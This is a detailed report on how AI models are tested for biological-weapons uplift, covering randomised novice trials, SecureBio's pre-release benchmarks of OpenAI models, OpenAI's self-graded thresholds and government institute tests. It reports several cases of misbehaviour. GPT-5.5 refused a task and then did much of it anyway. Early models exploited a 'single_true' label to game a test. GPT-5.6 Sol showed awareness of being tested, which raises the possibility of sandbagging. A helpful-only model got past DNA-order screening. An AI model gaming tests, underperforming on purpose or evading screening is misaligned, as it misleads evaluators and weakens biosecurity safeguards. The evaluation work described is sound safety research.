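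An outside team could challenge the claim without OpenAI's data or methods. It could use any training method within the assumed attacker's budget, and a much higher score than OpenAI's on the troubleshooting tests would show that OpenAI had underestimated the model. OpenAI would still decide whether that score amounted to High, using criteria it had not published.

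## Trials of whether AI helps people do laboratory biology

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss scored a model's answers, but the worry is what people could do with such answers. Outside groups can study this directly with a randomised trial. They randomly choose which volunteers may use AI, set everyone the same task, and compare the AI users with those who had only the internet. They don't need the model's weights or the developer's private questions, although they may need the developer's help to get a version that does not refuse.

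### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

A developer, OpenAI, ran one of the first large trials. Its paper *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, everyone wrote answers to five tasks from Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

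The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the gains were not statistically significant. The two groups' gains are hard to compare because the biologists used a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

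Critics objected to OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit for significance by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups would make 50 comparisons, so each would have to meet a limit of 0.1%. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He added that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that on one task four of the 25 with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

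Marcus was right about the correction. It guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which OpenAI considered potentially the worse mistake. The supporting figures are weaker evidence. The same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better biologists would tend to score higher on all of them. And if GPT-4 had made no difference, chance would put at least four of those five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

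The scoring also hid partial knowledge. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so a person with one gap in an otherwise correct plan could score much like someone who knew nothing. Walsh also noted that a company that pays for a trial of its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, while outsiders with their own money may not get the unreleased or modified version that matters. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, ran a trial at about the same time with 15 teams and two unnamed chatbots. It also found no significant effect, but some of its teams struggled with the chatbots' safety features. RAND then added a team with more experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams.

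Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its trial exactly, because the company withheld the tasks and most of the marking guide as information hazards. OpenAI also kept the trial small, because everyone who takes part learns about biological threats. With 25 people in each group, it could detect only very large effects.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The people in those trials did only written work. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt to find out. One of its senior authors works at METR.

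The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

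The tasks modelled reverse genetics (making a virus from its genetic sequence). Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Active Site gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

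Before the trial, Active Site registered its main outcome, the share of people who would complete the three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, but leaving out the others can upset the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and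 the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because reaching a late step requires passing the earlier ones.

The trial was only partly independent of the AI industry. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which is the AI developers' association, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the Packard Foundation. Employees of several AI companies helped design it. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publication and authorised it, although the funders had no power over the design. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Active Site registered its plans publicly and published its analysis code, so outsiders can check whether it changed its methods to suit the results. After the trial, Active Site lowered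 the standard for success in producing the virus by a factor of five because it had given participants too little material, but it did so before anyone knew which results belonged to which group.

### What the interval leaves open

Nine successes are too few to measure an effect precisely. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

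n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that Active Site aimed for. But when only 6.6% succeed without AI, a trial needs almost 350 people per group to detect a doubling.

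Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

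The interval runs from AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to AI making them more than two and a half times as likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of proof. Treating the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale closely reproduces the published 85.5%, and gives about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success. That is too high to reassure someone who considers a doubling dangerous.

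There is no agreed threshold for a dangerous effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. The trial's interval makes an effect that large very unlikely for these novices and these models. But forecasters in the same survey had greatly overestimated how well people with AI would do in the trial, and the link they drew between laboratory success and outbreaks is harder to check than that prediction was.

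The estimate also describes an average volunteer under unusual conditions. Participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, and an attacker could do both. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

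### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, and one of the five without it did. If o1 had no effect, a result at least this favourable to o1 would still occur about 26% of the time.

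The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four out of five with o1 and three out of five without, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two without o1. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The two laboratory trials had opposite problems. At Los Alamos, people without AI could often finish the task, at least with some help, which left AI little room to make a difference. At Active Site, hardly anyone in either group could finish. A sensitive trial needs a task that novices usually fail without AI but sometimes complete with it, and researchers can find one only by running expensive pilots. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where AI helps and where it misleads. Such records would help people design safeguards,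 but a government could not determine from them whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in a trial run entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The team came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio. People with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. The novices used ordinary models with safeguards, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

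This is the strongest evidence of uplift in any of these trials, but it has weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, with AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Their many answers are better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. They also knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some participants found published questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of the tests early.

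Amazon staff and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a larger written trial of an unnamed, unreleased model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports results from 527 people with a little scientific training. The participants wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists marked the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with it the next day.

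Gupta and colleagues counted AI as giving "material uplift" only if it improved both new and revised plans on the same measure by at least a tenth of the marking scale, and both improvements were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological plans met this rule, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans, but that did not make the plans much better overall. After the developers added safeguards against radiological misuse, a new test found no material uplift in any field.

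The team went further than OpenAI had with gpt-oss by publishing its rule. But the rule is strict, so a model that greatly helped people write new plans without helping with existing ones would pass as safe. Each biology group also had fewer than 50 people. Outsiders cannot re-test the claim without knowing which model it concerns.

| Trial | People | AI | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
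| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | Laboratory work | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without (first attempt) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Computer tasks | 4.16 times more accurate |
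| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices, about a quarter of them in biology | Unnamed, unreleased | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62 and Zhang and colleagues' begins at 2.63, so chance is unlikely to explain why one estimate is so much larger. Part of the difference comes from what the ratios measure. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions asked people to pick every correct statement from a list. Someone guessing about five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, and a score that low can easily quadruple. In Active Site's cell task, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. AI may still help more with digital work, as Chan and colleagues argue, but dividing 4.16 by 1.42 does not show how much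 more.

Active Site's records also point to some obstacles in the laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because videos show hand technique and what healthy cells look like. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the models' mistakes. Specialists write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the answer.

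Participants also left some of the models' ability unused. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have examined a picture of their cells or equipment. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. This elicitation gap on the user's side could shrink as people get used to AI or as companies improve their products, even if the models stay the same. But using AI more is not enough by itself, since the participants who used it most in Active Site's trial did no better with their cells than the others.

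Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills. AI could have a large effect by removing one obstacle for them, even if complete beginners still fail. Anthropic has run its own trials with biologists, but on written tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has studied how well AI helps people write laboratory protocols.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

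Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By the time of publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. If novices gained a lot from the models of 2025, they would probably gain at least as much from later ones, unless better safeguards prevented it. But a finding that AI gave little help can go out of date with the next release, so Zhang and colleagues' result should last longer than Hong and colleagues'.

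Academic tests of AI often use models that are already old, too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models, most of them published between 2022 and early 2026. It scored the models on Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the model tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test was 10.45 points, or about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year. In slightly over half of the papers, the abstract's conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested.

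The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers, which they classified using an AI model. Their study covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but not biosecurity as a separate field. A paper that tested an old model may still have reached the correct conclusion, since a newer model might have given the same result.

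The trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they used leading models and added new ones along the way. Their results became less current during the months of analysis and writing. Faster publication would help, but the eight weeks in the laboratory and the time needed to recruit people and run pilots would remain.

No completed laboratory trial of a model released in 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. The closest is a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Novices did tasks outside the laboratory with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and Reflection found no significant difference between the two. This comparison can suggest whether Beam helps novices more than a model they could already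 download, but not how much more either model helps than the internet alone. A small trial could also miss a real difference. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. Because Beam has open weights, outsiders could later repeat those trials on the same model.

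## SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release

A laboratory trial takes months, but an outsider with a ready set of questions can test a new model within days. If the model is closed-weight, the developer must first give the outsider access. In 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, which had already tested gpt-oss, access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing them. SecureBio chose its own methods and published its own reports, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, although most of the questions are not public.

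### What OpenAI let SecureBio use

SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5, saved before its release, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI turned off the filters in its service that block dangerous biology requests, but the model could still refuse because OpenAI had trained it to. Refusals hardly affected the four knowledge tests. The later version answered every question on two of them and refused 0.1% of the questions on the third and 4.9% on the fourth. It refused much more often on longer tasks using software tools, and on some of those it made too few real attempts for SecureBio to judge its ability.

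For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", so SecureBio could compare what the model could do with what the release version would do. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it. Testing a helpful-only model still does not show what further training could add, which OpenAI had tried to find out with gpt-oss.

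METR (2026) argues that outsiders also cannot establish in an ordinary pre-release test whether training is making models better behaved or only better at evading monitors, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reasoned about the test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. A model that suspects it is taking a biology test might deliberately do badly or refuse more often. High scores are still reliable in this respect, since a model cannot fake knowledge it lacks.

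### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. The test covers methods that could be used for good or harm, but leaves out openly hazardous material and general molecular biology.

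The marking is harsh. Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly with probability a, and that the judgements are independent. The chance of getting a whole question with k statements right is then

score = aᵏ.

With six statements per question, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get only about 22% of the questions right, close to the 22.1% average of the 36 virologists who took the test. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which on the same assumptions means judging about 90% of the statements correctly. The model scored more than twice as high as the average expert, but it may have been only about 12 percentage points better at telling a true statement from a false one. Both comparisons are fair, and the one based on whole questions matters because one wrong belief can be enough to ruin a laboratory experiment.

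OpenAI also runs the test, and treats a score of 31% as a sign that a model may have reached the company's High threshold for biology. It took that figure from the expert at the 78th percentile, who scored 30.8%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three models in the GPT-5.6 family exceeded it. OpenAI can still use the test to compare models' knowledge of practical virology, but it learns very little when a new leading model passes 31%.

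### Scores above the experts

SecureBio used three other knowledge tests. One covers the molecular biology methods that any laboratory needs, and another covers work with human pathogens that experts consider especially dangerous. The third, World-Class Bio, has 96 open questions about things that only a handful of specialists know, and answers are marked against a list of points they must or must not contain. The table gives SecureBio's results as percentages and includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

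| Test | GPT-5.5 (April version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (best version) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2 | 60.0 | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2 | 68.3 | 61.6 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both outscored the human experts on all four tests, except that one specialist, who had answered only two questions, beat GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. SecureBio often gave experts only part of a test, so some of the human scores are rough.

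SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin can only describe how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the same questions, which it did at least ten times. It leaves out the effect of chance in the choice of questions, which adds a second margin of about 5.5 points by the usual formula for 322 questions. Most of that effect is shared by two models tested on the same questions, so SecureBio can compare them more precisely than it can estimate either one's knowledge of virology.

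The size of the gain on World-Class Bio is harder to establish because the reported scores for GPT-5.5 differ. SecureBio's April report gave GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2%, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7%. SecureBio's later summary also gives a gain of about nine points, rather than the fifteen implied by the April score. Leaving out the questions that GPT-5.5 refused would raise the April score only to 55.9%. SecureBio may have tested a later version of GPT-5.5 or used different supporting software. Someone with the questions and both models could find out which.

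### Longer tasks and conversations

SecureBio also gave the models multi-step computer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot or using specialised AI tools to redesign a protein. In ReproBAIT, a model reads a scientific paper about an AI tool for biology and tries to rebuild the tool. The tools GPT-5.6 Sol built achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average. Another test asked models to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The helpful-only version set a record with an approach that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice, while the release version refused.

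GPT-5.5 often refused a protein-design task and then did part of it anyway. In one planning task, it began every attempt with a refusal, but in many of them it went on to research an "alternative" that met much of the marking scheme for the original request. An evaluator would have to look at both the refusals and the score to see that the model often refused but was less safe than its refusals suggested.

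Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. One of them described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished follow-up study, which it is unlikely to have memorised. Another time, the model misread a paper and defended its mistake until the scientist pointed it out.

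The scientists found that GPT-5.5 usually answered dangerous requests with general ideas and withheld practical detail. They thought this would make it less helpful to novices, but that an experienced person could still use it to find bottlenecks and plan research. An innocent-sounding explanation sometimes weakened the refusals, and SecureBio did not systematically test how well they would withstand a determined user. According to OpenAI's card, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These are the judgements of experienced scientists, but unlike in the trials of novices, nobody measured how much a similar expert would have achieved without the model.

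### Why most readers cannot see the questions

SecureBio has two reasons for keeping questions private. The first is that a published set of questions and answers about handling especially dangerous pathogens could serve as a troubleshooting manual. This reason is weaker for the Virology Capabilities Test, because SecureBio left openly hazardous material out of it.

The second reason, which applies to all the tests, is contamination. A model that has trained on the questions may score well from memory and so look more dangerous than it is. SecureBio also worries that a company could use leaked questions to train its model to do badly on a test while its real ability kept growing, because scores now affect which safeguards a developer must add.

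Because the questions are not public, readers have to take their quality on trust. They cannot check whether the official answers are right, whether the wording gives some of them away, or whether a supposedly rare piece of knowledge is in a textbook. Even the number of questions is hard to verify. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives 350 for the virology test, while SecureBio and OpenAI's next card both give 322. The discrepancy may reflect a slip or a different version of the test, and it probably matters little, but readers could count the questions if the test were public. In a discussion summarised by UK AISI, evaluators left open the question of how much to disclose.

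SecureBio's statement of principles describes several protections against contamination. For example, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest, as a model that had memorised the shared questions should. Small gaps are hard to detect, though. If the private set had 50 questions and the model scored about 55%, the gap between its scores on that set and on a set of 322 would have to be roughly 15 points to clearly exceed chance.

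SecureBio also adds canary strings to its files. These are pieces of text that occur nowhere else, so a developer can search for them and remove the files from its training data. If a model can reproduce a canary string, it was probably trained on the file. The string does not help if somebody copies a question without it.

Developers receive only overall scores, so they cannot tell which questions a model got wrong and train it on those. Their contracts also forbid them to train on any part of the tests. SecureBio partly relies on that promise, because any question it asks a closed model passes through the developer's computers, even if SecureBio never sends the answer. OpenAI runs and marks the virology test itself, so it must have the questions and some way of checking the answers.

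### Tests that OpenAI writes, holds and marks

In SecureBio's private tests, the examiner is at least separate from OpenAI. OpenAI classifies its models mainly using tests that it holds and marks itself. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing group Humane Intelligence, criticised this practice at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

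The marking rule alone can change the verdict, as the Tacit Knowledge test, also used on gpt-oss, shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 63.3% on its 60 questions, or 90.0% if refusals count as right answers. That corresponds to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. If c is the share of right answers and r the share of refusals, there are three ways to mark the test:

- refusals count as wrong: c = 63.3%
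- refusals are left out: c / (1 − r) = 86.4%
- refusals count as right: c + r = 90.0%

OpenAI's threshold is 80%, so the model is below it by the first rule and above it by the other two. OpenAI uses the third rule as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio leaves refusals out of many of its comparisons, which can mislead when a model refuses often. With refusals left out, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's pathogen test, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been easier. SecureBio marks such results with a warning. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this problem.

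OpenAI also decides how a model's scores determine its classification. GPT-6 Astra passed the thresholds on three of its four tests for High but scored 45.4% on ProtocolQA, below the 54% threshold, even with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution. In 2025, o3 showed the same pattern of results, and OpenAI classified it as below High. The two decisions could both be right, since the set of tests has changed and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable. But an outsider who knew only how many thresholds a model had passed could not have predicted either decision.

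OpenAI's next threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could carry out the whole process without a person. GPT-6 Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests OpenAI now uses for Critical. In one test, the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein. In another, it predicts how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. For three of the four tests, OpenAI obtained laboratory measurements that its collaborators had not yet published.

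Unpublished results make good test material, because a model cannot have been trained on them and the laboratory has already established the right answers. But outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to those results. They could once the collaborators publish, but by then developers may have trained newer models on the data. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for these tests is difficult, and it consulted 14 outside experts. On the coronavirus test, its helpful-only model scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, but readers have little basis for judging whether a score of 0.75 would be dangerous or 0.45 is harmless.

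OpenAI has disclosed faults in its own tests. One older test asked models to find the one protein out of five that bound to a target, without telling them that there was only one. When OpenAI read the records of the models' work, it found that some unfinished versions of the models had worked out that there was only one from a software label containing "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. An outsider who had seen only the scores could not have found the fault.

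OpenAI is adding more tests of this type. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI calls it exploratory, which is sensible with so few results.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept inviting SecureBio to test its models after GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had access to a near-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. The model got the highest virology score SecureBio had recorded, but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). The helpful-only version scored 83% on ReproBAIT, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. OpenAI's previous card had given the helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 85%, so readers who compared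 the two cards without noticing that the tasks differed would have thought there was no progress.

The next round is the clearest example of what an outside test can achieve before a release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October and received the first findings four days later. With the service's filters turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one of SecureBio's hazardous tasks, although earlier models had usually refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

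Ordinary users would not have encountered the fault directly, because every version with the full safeguards refused the task throughout. But the fault would have left the filters as the only barrier. SecureBio found it early enough for OpenAI to fix it before release, which readers of a system card published on release day could not have done. SecureBio's own summary became public on 2 December, 15 days after the release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model as High for biology and chemistry. Since OpenAI was not claiming that the model was harmless, SecureBio's work bears more on how capable the model is and how well the safeguards hold.

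### Who grants access, pays and can object

SecureBio works under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators to which it belongs. SecureBio helped write the standard, which developers do not have to accept. As SecureBio applies it, evaluators are expected to obtain enough access, and to say publicly if they did not. They must choose their own methods, control their own conclusions and disclose conflicts of interest. They should also publish their settings and results, except for hazardous or confidential information, in enough detail for readers to interpret them. SecureBio staff also helped write the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues.

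Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information. Under SecureBio's rules, developers cannot have a result removed because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio must tell readers if a cut affects its conclusions. METR had weaker protection when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

SecureBio has used this freedom to publish unflattering results. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release on 26 June 2026, SecureBio tested its safeguards with *BioTIER*, a set of 542 requests written by 15 experts (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). A model should refuse 398 of these requests when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio had learned little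 about GPT-5.5's safeguards from the same test before that model's release, because OpenAI had turned off the filters.

Money is a second possible source of pressure. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay, and payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator that relies on repeat invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with a company even if it takes no money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that charitable funding is unpredictable and too small, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. That would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, although the money would still come from the industry they test.

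Access is the harder problem, because SecureBio can refuse to run a test on bad terms but cannot make a company give it a model, an extra week or a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) likewise says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

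### What the law requires

The strongest existing commitment to outside testing is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the duties the AI Act has imposed on them since August 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI has, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the developers' own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

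California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to say how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. But an audit may be only a review, with no new test of the model. Yearly audits may also come too late to affect a release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within five months.

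SecureBio wants the American government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. A company could still refuse the tests, but it would lose the government as a customer. SecureBio also proposes legal protection for developers that submit their models for testing and deal with the risks found. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check models and award a seal of approval.

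## Government testing by the US and UK institutes

Unlike SecureBio, governments can test AI models using classified material and officials with security clearances. The United States and Britain each have an institute that tests new models, often before release. But neither institute has published much about biology, and the most detailed public account of a government biology test on a named model still seems to date from 2024.

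### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes, both then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests on Claude during a limited period before the release and told Anthropic the first results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both examined whether the model could help with practical biological research. On that question, the British institute said only that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

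The US institute tested the models on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions that includes ProtocolQA. It compared the models with experts who had doctorates.

| Subject | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better than experts | Weaker |
| Planning how to clone DNA | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
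| Fixing laboratory procedures | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Reading scientific figures | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Reading tables of data | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The testers gave the models a programming tool with biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the experts had also used software. The tool raised Claude's score on the sequence questions from well below the experts' score to slightly above it.

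The experts could skip a question, but the testers made the models answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, they credited the experts with what guessing would have earned on the questions they skipped:

adjusted expert score = c + a/k

Here c is the share of questions the experts got right, a is the share they skipped, and k is the number of possible answers. If experts got 60% of four-option questions right and skipped 20%, their score would be counted as 65%.

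US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1 that didn't have all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the release. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to compensate, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They also asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, which raised its score to the experts' level. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so luck may have contributed to that result. The testers didn't try this method on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

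The American testers also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Its scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated them. But the marking was strict, and in one case o1 got no credit for answering 380 when the correct length was 379.

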